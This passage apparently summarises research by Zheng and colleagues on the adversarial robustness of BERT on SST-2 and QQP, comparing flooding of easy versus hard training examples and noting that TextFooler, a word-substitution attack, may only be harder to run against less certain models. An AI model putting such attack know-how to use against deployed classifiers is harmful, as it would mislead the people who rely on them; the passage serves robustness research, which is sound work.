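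Zheng and colleagues then kept all the data but used flooding to stop the model from fitting some of it too closely. Flooding the easiest half raised robust accuracy to 46.0% on SST-2 and 39.4% on QQP, while flooding the hardest half gave only 11.9% and 27.6%. Lee and colleagues found the reverse for images, where softening the labels of hard examples raised robustness and softening those of easy ones lowered it.

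The text result looks closer to Yu and colleagues' view that small losses cause robust overfitting, but the settings differ too much to settle the dispute. BERT was not trained on attacked text here, so robust overfitting in the usual sense could not occur. Zheng and colleagues leave adversarial training to future work. Their largest gains also need checking with other attacks, because TextFooler first identifies the words that most affect the prediction, and training a model to be less certain may only make those words harder to find.
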